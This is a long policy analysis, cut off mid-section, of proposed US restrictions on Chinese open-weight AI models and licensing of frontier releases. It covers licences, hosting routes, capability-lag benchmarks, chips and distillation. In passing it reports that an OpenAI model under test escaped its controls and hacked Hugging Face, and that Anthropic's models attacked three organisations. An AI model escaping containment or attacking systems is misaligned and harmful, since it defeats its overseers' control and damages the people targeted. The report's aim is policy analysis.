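# Restricting Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and Licensing Frontier Models: Effects on US–China Competition

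## Open-weight models and how Chinese ones reach American companies

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained models for anyone to download and run on their own computers. Chinese companies publish the strongest of these models, and American companies use them widely. During 2026, officials and lawmakers in Washington debated two kinds of legal restrictions on advanced AI. One would limit American use of Chinese open-weight models. The other would require developers to get a public authority's permission before releasing their most capable models, with criminal penalties for releasing them without it. Both would change the competition between the leading American developers, which mostly sell access to models they don't publish, and the leading Chinese developers, which mostly publish theirs.

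### Weights, tokens and licences

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. To run a model, software splits the user's text into tokens (pieces that average about three quarters of an English word), converts them into numbers and multiplies these through the weights to predict the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, meaning processing power, can therefore run the model without asking its maker. The file is often very large. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

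Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the standard definitions in *Two Loops* (2026). Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own interface or an approved API, a paid connection that carries requests to a model on someone else's computers. Open models range from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data, to open-weight ones, whose developers release only the weights. Most models described as open are open-weight, so users can run and alter them but can't rebuild them from scratch. More than one company can sell a closed model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went on general sale through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in September 2026, according to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (AWS 2026).

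Sellers of API access charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model produces than for the text sent to it. At launch, Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sending a 7,500-word document (about 10,000 tokens) and getting a 750-word answer (about 1,000 tokens) would have cost 3 cents for the input and 1.5 cents for the output.

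What a person may do with downloaded weights depends on the licence. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026 under the MIT licence, a short, standard software licence, according to The National Law Review. It lets anyone use, change, and sell the model, merge it into other products, and pass it on, all free of charge. Users must keep the copyright notice with the copies and accept the model without any warranty. The licence doesn't limit the size of the user's business, and it has no clause that lets Z.ai end the permission later. An American cloud company could therefore sell GLM-5.2 without paying or notifying Z.ai.

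Moonshot's terms are stricter, and have become more so over time. Under the Kimi K2 licence of July 2025, a company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product. For K3, Moonshot added a condition for companies that sell model access as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of the model. Willison observed that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". Moonshot put the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, online in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro carries both conditions, according to Metro Libre's Spanish-language report *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos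 de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### The developers

Four Chinese developers matter most here. Moonshot AI, founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. Z.ai, a spin-off of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. The leading American developers are Anthropic (Claude, including the Fable and Mythos models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), and all three keep the weights of their best models private.

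Chinese companies do not always publish their models' weights. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it did so badly that the company switched to publishing weights, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Luong leaves open whether Chinese openness reflects a strategic preference or an adaptation to scarce chips. The answer affects how these companies would respond to an American restriction, since a company that published its weights to win foreign users would have less reason to continue if it lost them.

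The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List on 16 January 2025, which means Americans may not supply it with controlled items without a licence. The listing does not by itself forbid Americans to use what Z.ai has published, and about thirteen months later Amazon was selling access to two of Z.ai's GLM models. The National Law Review still warns that a business with export-control exposure can violate the rules through the way it deals with a Chinese model.

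### Four routes to an American user

The same Chinese model can reach an American company in four ways, which differ in who sees the data, who earns the money and whom a government could order to stop.

| Route | Who holds the customer's data | Who earns the money | Whom an American order could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer | The American customer, and payments to the developer |
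| An American hosting provider or cloud | The host | The host; for Kimi K3, Moonshot as well | The host |
| A download onto the company's own machines | The company itself | Whoever supplies the computers | Each company that has a copy |
| An American product built on a modified copy | The product's maker or its host | The product's maker; sometimes the developer | The product's maker |

**The developer's own service.** This route raises the most serious data concerns. In its February 2026 privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) states that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China and uses it for purposes that include training its models. The policy does not cover people who use another company's application built on DeepSeek's platform. The application's operator is responsible for their data, so an American start-up that connects its product to DeepSeek has to answer to its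 own customers for where their text goes.

Moonshot stores conversations from its Kimi chat service on servers in mainland China and may train on them after removing identifying details, unless the user writes in to opt out, according to Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*. For the API, Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security* promises no training on customers' inputs or outputs but doesn't name the country where data is stored. Opper's *Moonshot AI*, a reseller's listing, says a Singapore company operates the API on servers around the world. Using the Kimi chat app therefore does send data to China, but it is unproven that using the API does. The Chinese government could order a company in Beijing or Hangzhou to switch off its service. American officials could not do so directly, though they could forbid Americans to buy from it.

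A hosting provider runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access to them. In February 2026 AWS added six models to Bedrock, its service for businesses, all from Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba) (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). On a page for its hosted models, AWS promises that data stays in the customer's region and does not go to the model's developer. Together AI (2026), a smaller American host, offers Kimi K3 from computers in the United States and promises to keep none of the customer's data. Such hosting removes most of the problem for a company worried about Chinese access to its documents, but it does not remove concerns about what the model itself might do, such as writing insecure code.

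Until K3, a host could download a Kimi model and sell tokens without a deal, and Moonshot earned nothing from the sales. K3's licence requires almost every commercial host to sign a contract. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, which cites Reuters. The parties had not yet settled what customer data Moonshot could see, or how to audit token counts, which are made by the same company that pays Moonshot. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September, and the revenue sharing took effect then, according to a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026).

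These contracts make hosts easier to regulate. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government prohibit merely using downloaded weights, since a download may count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, which American law gives officials several ways to block. Hosts also impose their own terms on customers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to build a competing AI system, a restriction that is not in the MIT licence.

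A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own machines keeps its data in-house and pays only for chips and electricity. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers post their weights, did this after an OpenAI model under test escaped its controls and hacked the site. Hugging Face first gave the intrusion data to an American closed model, whose safeguards mistook the request for a hacking attempt and blocked it. Its staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure to analyse and respond to the attack, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. This is only one case, and a closed model with different safeguards might have worked as well, but it shows how having its own copy of a model can help a company in an emergency.

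No developer or government can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. A ban could make running it illegal, but officials would then have to enforce the ban against each holder. In practice, a model's size limits who can run it. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion weights, about a quarter as many as K3. The Next Web judges that only a handful of organisations can assemble the compute K3 needs. If the best open-weight models keep growing, more of their American users will depend on hosts, and officials could enforce an order against the few large companies that host them.

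Some Chinese models reach American customers as modified copies inside American products. Developers often take published weights and train them further on their own data, a step known as post-training. By Luong's figures, Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 such derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, has acknowledged that it built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Customers of such a product pay an American company and may never learn where the weights came from. Some would learn it from the attribution that Moonshot's naming rule requires, but Together AI advertises that its own customers may drop the attribution.

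A model can also have both Chinese and American origins. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models to reason like its R1 model, and some of them started from Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta. Any law that restricts "Chinese models" would have to specify whether models like these count as Chinese, and how much further training would make a copy of Kimi American.

### Why both policies came up in mid-2026

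Two events pushed both policies forward at the same time. On 12 June the Commerce Department, in an unpublished letter, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without an export licence. This halted a release although no law required releases to be approved. On 16 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's later disclosure that its own models had attacked three organisations, strengthened the case for testing models before release. Soon people who wanted a standing rule for American releases and people who wanted to keep Chinese models out were making their cases at the same time, often about the same models.

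K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's own service, and demand was so heavy that the company paused new sign-ups. The model topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, at a much lower price than comparable American models. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown to the release of the weights on 27 July, and Moonshot published them that day. When Willison wrote about the release, seven hosts were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing providers.

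American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which means training a model on Fable 5's outputs to copy some of its abilities. Moonshot denies it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thought Fable 5 was too recent to have had much effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless suggested putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

As of early December 2026, no general rule forbids American companies to use Chinese open-weight models or requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Washington has instead acted on chips. A new Commerce Department rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers above a set amount of compute 90 days to obtain an American licence. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal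 in Indonesia* (2026). The rule affects how Moonshot gets computing power, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading Moonshot's Kimi models.

Whether either policy would help the United States depends on three effects. The first is on the capability lag, the number of months between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese one that performs as well. A restriction might lengthen the lag by cutting Chinese developers' income, and an approval regime might shorten it by delaying American releases. The second is on competition in the American market, where open-weight models give buyers an alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A law that removed the best open-weight models could give those three companies more power over prices. The third is on companies that have already built on another developer's open weights, and it depends on whether a replacement exists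 and what it would cost.

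## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and why

Analysts measure a capability lag by scoring a Chinese model, finding the American model that scored about the same, and counting the months between the two releases. They disagree about the scoring, and in spring 2026 their estimates of the lag for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranged from about two months to about eight.

### A worked case: DeepSeek V4 Pro

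The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. It considers two of them uncontaminated, meaning that developers are unlikely to have trained on the answers. One is a semi-private set of reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The other is PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

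A plain average of the nine percentages would mix easy tests with hard ones. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has a capability θ*i*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p*ij* = σ(θ*i* − δ*j*), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) solves it half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting the five subject areas equally. It reported capability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

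For illustration, the last column below gives each model's chance, calculated from CAISI's scores, of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

| Model | Released | CAISI's score | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
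| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. V4 Pro came out in late April 2026, so the lag is a little over eight months.

The statistical error in the score hardly affects this result. If GPT-5 scored near 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 eight and a half months later, the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

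CAISI's own results show the same split. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it on both science benchmarks and all three mathematics competitions. It fell well behind on PortBench (44% against 60%), the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (46% against 63%) and a set of hacking challenges (an estimated 32% against 46%). Most leading models now score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

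CAISI's method has weaknesses too. A single capability number poorly describes a model that is strong at mathematics but weak at hacking. CAISI also ran every model through the same simple agent program with a fixed token budget. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may understate the abilities of a model that works best with its maker's own tools.

### Estimates for later models

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The evaluators had downloaded the weights and run them on their own cloud servers. By these comparisons, GLM-5.2 trailed by six months overall and four in hacking. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in mid-April, and Opus 4.8, released in late May, which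 implies a lag of two months at most. Much of the disagreement again comes from PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%.

CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by eight months in April and six in June, but some of that narrowing may come from a change in the tests it used. The June assessment, of GLM-5.2, left out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one of the tests on which DeepSeek had done worst in April.

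Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and calculates a lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag staying between four and 14 months. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

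Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Comparing open and closed models is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American ones. Epoch used a generous rule for catching up. It resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

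Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale. The American frontier stood at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5, so K2.6 arrived about five months after American models had passed its level. The average gap between open models and the frontier implies a longer lag. It was eight points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. At that rate, eight points take about seven months, which is close to CAISI's figure for V4 Pro.

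Government testers published results for Kimi K3 only on hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scored how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained control over what code the target runs, the most serious result, which the most capable American models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between 28 and 29. The testers did not give K3's lag in months, and they warned that its overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark.

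K3 was thus clearly better at hacking than the Chinese model released a month earlier, but still far from the American frontier. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months before. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch gap of the same length as a general difference in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Barry's figure covers only hacking.

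### Why votes, indexes and government tests disagree

In July 2026, Kimi K3 was first, a few points behind or far behind, depending on the test. It led Code Arena's front-end board, where people compare web pages built by different models and vote for the one they prefer. K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. On the usual rating scale, a 48-point lead means voters would choose K3's page about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of expert-level mathematics, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. Voters can judge how a page looks and works, but few could check a research-level proof.

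Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within three points of the American model Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Opus 4.8, which it outscored, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Taken at face value, the index therefore gives a lag of five to seven weeks. On this evidence, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3's scores with earlier estimates of a six- to 12-month lag. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as the best guess, because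 K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

An October change to the same index supports that suspicion. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese technology report, explains that version 5, introduced on 28 October, gives 60% of the weight to private test sets or hidden answers. The best open model trailed the leader by three points on the previous version and by 12 on version 5, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had yet to publish. The models hadn't changed, so the wider gap came from the new tests and weighting. When Tom's Hardware compared scores after Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November, K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Fable 5.2 had 65.

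The measured gap between Chinese and American models can depend heavily on the index used. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3% behind American ones, a record low, after DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported that estimate in October. Weeks later, the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

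Private tests don't always favour American models. FrontierCode 2.0, one part of the new index, has the maintainers of real software projects decide whether they would accept a model's change to their code. V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to ITHome. Chinese developers are also not the only ones aiming at public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says companies commonly buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. Epoch AI nonetheless finds that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open models tune harder for the public ones.

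The measured lag also depends on what a test asks models to do, because AI keeps outgrowing its tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era. One alternative is to measure the length of the tasks a model can finish. The non-profit METR estimates the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that each model completes half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also found that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11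 months. That is an extrapolation, and the October results on private tests do not fit it well.

The table shows the spread for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The Artificial Analysis rows come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches each open model to the earliest closed model with the same index score.

| Chinese model | Who scored it | American model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
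| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

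The figures showing a longer lag are more reliable for most purposes. CAISI's tests include tasks that developers could not have prepared for, and the gap measured by Artificial Analysis widened when its tests moved toward such tasks. A lag of about six months fits CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, Epoch's stricter rule and Barry's finding on hacking. The shorter figures are still useful to a buyer whose work resembles the public tests, such as a company that wants attractive web pages.

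A Chinese developer can also fall further behind in ability while its lag in months stays constant, because models are now improving faster. On Epoch's index, seven months of progress added about 3.5 points at the pace of the older, non-reasoning models and adds about eight points now.

### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these figures compare models that someone outside the developer could test. Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, competitive or commercial reasons, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the benchmark of browser flaws, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

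*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed the American frontier by about six months. Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026, and it slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Artificial Analysis index, a lag of two months by release date. But the comment argues that the true gap was longer because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The claim about Moonshot's timing is a guess. Still, developers with fewer rivals ahead of them can wait to release a model, while those trying to win users by publishing weights have a strong reason to hurry.

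The relevant lag depends on the question. An American company can only choose among released models, so the lag between those affects its costs and products. An official worried about which country will first have an AI system able to break into a power grid needs to know the lag between the best models that exist, including unreleased ones. Outsiders can't measure that lag because they haven't tested the unreleased models.

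### Compute

Chinese developers train their models with much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, roughly 11 times as many. It estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels both American figures speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

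Chinese developers have nonetheless used their compute efficiently. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth of the operations to train that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, and it scored around 20 points higher on the index. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took almost exactly as many operations as gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the following month, and it scored five points higher. Tuning for public benchmarks may account for part of that lead, but the comparison still makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers trail because their methods are worse.

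The main obstacle is chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) in the low-precision arithmetic used to run models, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50. Huawei's chip has 144 gigabytes of memory against 288 for Nvidia's, and moves data to and from it at 4 terabytes a second against 19 to 22. Matching one Rubin would take 25 Huawei chips on peak arithmetic and about five on memory speed. Memory speed often limits how fast a large model produces text, so Huawei's disadvantage in running models is probably smaller than the 25-fold gap in peak arithmetic.

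China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could make enough. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power helps it run inefficient chips. But China is limited by its production of advanced chips and memory, which is still far behind, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an analysis by Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI.

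Chinese companies have worked around the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department's new licensing rule for data centres, from November 2026, targets this practice, and two early reports suggest that it is having an effect. The region now has spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware, and Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Reuters. Both reports date from the rule's first weeks, and Z.ai may have had other reasons for the delays. The rule can't have caused the lags measured so far, because it would affect only models trained after it took effect.

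Lea draws a different conclusion from the LiveBench scores, questioning whether the American chip controls work because Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of domestic hardware. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. The strength of this argument depends on the choice of test, since the gap looks much larger on the private tests than the 3% that Lea relies on. Chinese developers have clearly adapted to the chip shortage, but the evidence that they have overcome it is weak.

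### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it very many questions and tasks, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Replies that include intermediate reasoning are especially useful, because the weaker model learns the steps as well as the answer. Distillation costs far less than working out the same skills by trial and error, but it requires access to the stronger model and transfers only what users can see of that model's output. American developers therefore hide much of the reasoning, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against copying.

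Moonshot denies the American charge that it distilled Fable 5 to make K3, and the timing weakens the charge. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 appeared, and the Commerce Department's letter barred foreign access to it for part of that time. Lambert's doubt that Fable 5 had much effect is therefore reasonable, but the dates do not rule out that Moonshot copied older Claude models over a longer period.

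How much distillation contributes is much less certain than whether it happens. thezvi calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. That is consistent with distillation, since copied replies are mostly used in post-training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. This could be because the American models on sale block many requests for attack code, leaving little hacking skill in their replies to copy. But a shortage of compute could produce the same uneven results, and none of these sources separates the two effects.

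Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine if the defences against distillation hold. It shows no calculation, and the projection rests partly on the new limits on renting chips. Because the two changes came within weeks of each other, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed if Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027.

### Published research, talent and revenue

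Chinese developers publish many of their methods along with their weights, and they borrow from one another. Z.ai built GLM-5 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention and had already been using DeepSeek's training recipes, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. In an ordinary model, each token draws on every earlier token, so compute grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention saves compute on long documents by having each token draw on only a selected few. A developer that reuses a tested method also spends less compute on failed experiments, which matters most to a company short of chips. American companies can read the same papers, so this sharing explains how Chinese developers keep up with one another better than it explains their gap with the United States.

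Qian sees talent as flowing from China to the United States, although some prominent people have returned, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian also reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. The chip shortage makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to recruit, since their researchers have less freedom to try out ideas.

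Chinese developers don't have the data advantage that some American commentators fear. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep their material closed to outsiders, so American and Chinese laboratories pre-train on much the same internet. Recent gains have come more from post-training. It took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024, and a SemiAnalysis projection cited by Qian puts its share at 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies specialised data for post-training is at an early stage.

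Revenue pays for chips, people and data, and Chinese developers have far less of it. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year. Even if Z.ai doubled its revenue again in 2026, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Z.ai can also raise money from investors. Its initial public offering in Hong Kong in January raised $558 million, and its market value had reached about $65 billion by July. Investors may keep Chinese developers going for some time, but Lea thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war in China.

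### Which causes each policy would reach

A restriction on Chinese models and an approval regime for American ones would bear on the causes of the lag as follows:

- Compute is mainly a matter for export controls, which neither policy changes. A restriction could reach it indirectly by reducing the income that Chinese developers spend on chips.
- Distillation depends on Chinese access to American models, so a restriction on American access to Chinese models would leave it alone. An approval regime would postpone it, because outsiders cannot copy a model through its API before the model is on sale.
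- Published research would still reach Chinese laboratories under either policy. A restriction might lead some of them to publish less, if they publish partly to win American users.
- Neither policy would do much about talent, since pay and access to chips drive most of the difference.
- Revenue is the cause that a restriction touches most directly, to the extent that Chinese developers earn it from Americans. An approval regime could add to their revenue if customers bought Chinese models while waiting for American ones.
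- Release dates are part of how analysts measure the lag. If approval held back an American model for two months, the lag between released models could shrink by up to two months, while the lag between the best models in the laboratories stayed the same.

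## What restricting access to Chinese models could mean

Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models range from a published warning to an import ban with prison terms. As of early December 2026, the only American rules that forbid using Chinese models cover government systems, government devices and work on government contracts. Measures that would bind private companies in general exist only as ideas, abandoned drafts or a stalled bill. The table lists eight measures, from mildest to harshest as written.

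| Measure | Legal authority | What it forbids, and to whom | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | None needed | Nothing | None | Officials dropped one on Chinese laboratories; agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Public disclosure | Not named | Companies may not keep their use of Chinese models private | Not named | Treasury and White House officials have discussed it |
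| Ban in federal systems and contracts | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Civilian agencies may not buy or run the named products; contractors may not use them on agency work | Breach of contract | In force for DeepSeek only |
| Removal from critical infrastructure | A new law, or rules from each sector's regulator | Operators may not use Chinese models in sensitive functions | Not named | House committees recommended it in November |
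| Liability for American hosts | An executive order, which would need a statute behind it | Hosts may not offer Chinese models without guaranteeing their security | Liability for breaches | Officials dropped it |
| Commerce supply-chain rules | Executive Order 13873, under the emergency economic powers act | People under American jurisdiction may not make the transactions a rule names | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Officials dropped a 2025 draft |
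| Entity List designation | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Nobody may supply controlled items to the listed company without a licence | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 |
| Import ban (S.321) | The bill itself | Nobody may import AI technology developed in China | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Introduced in January 2025; no co-sponsors |

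Trump administration officials considered and dropped four of these measures before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, and that summer it circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory about threats from Chinese laboratories. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

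Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked each of these plans. Some of those officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left the White House, and K3 revived the push for a ban in July. The drafts are not public, so outsiders can't check what they would have banned.

### Warnings and disclosure

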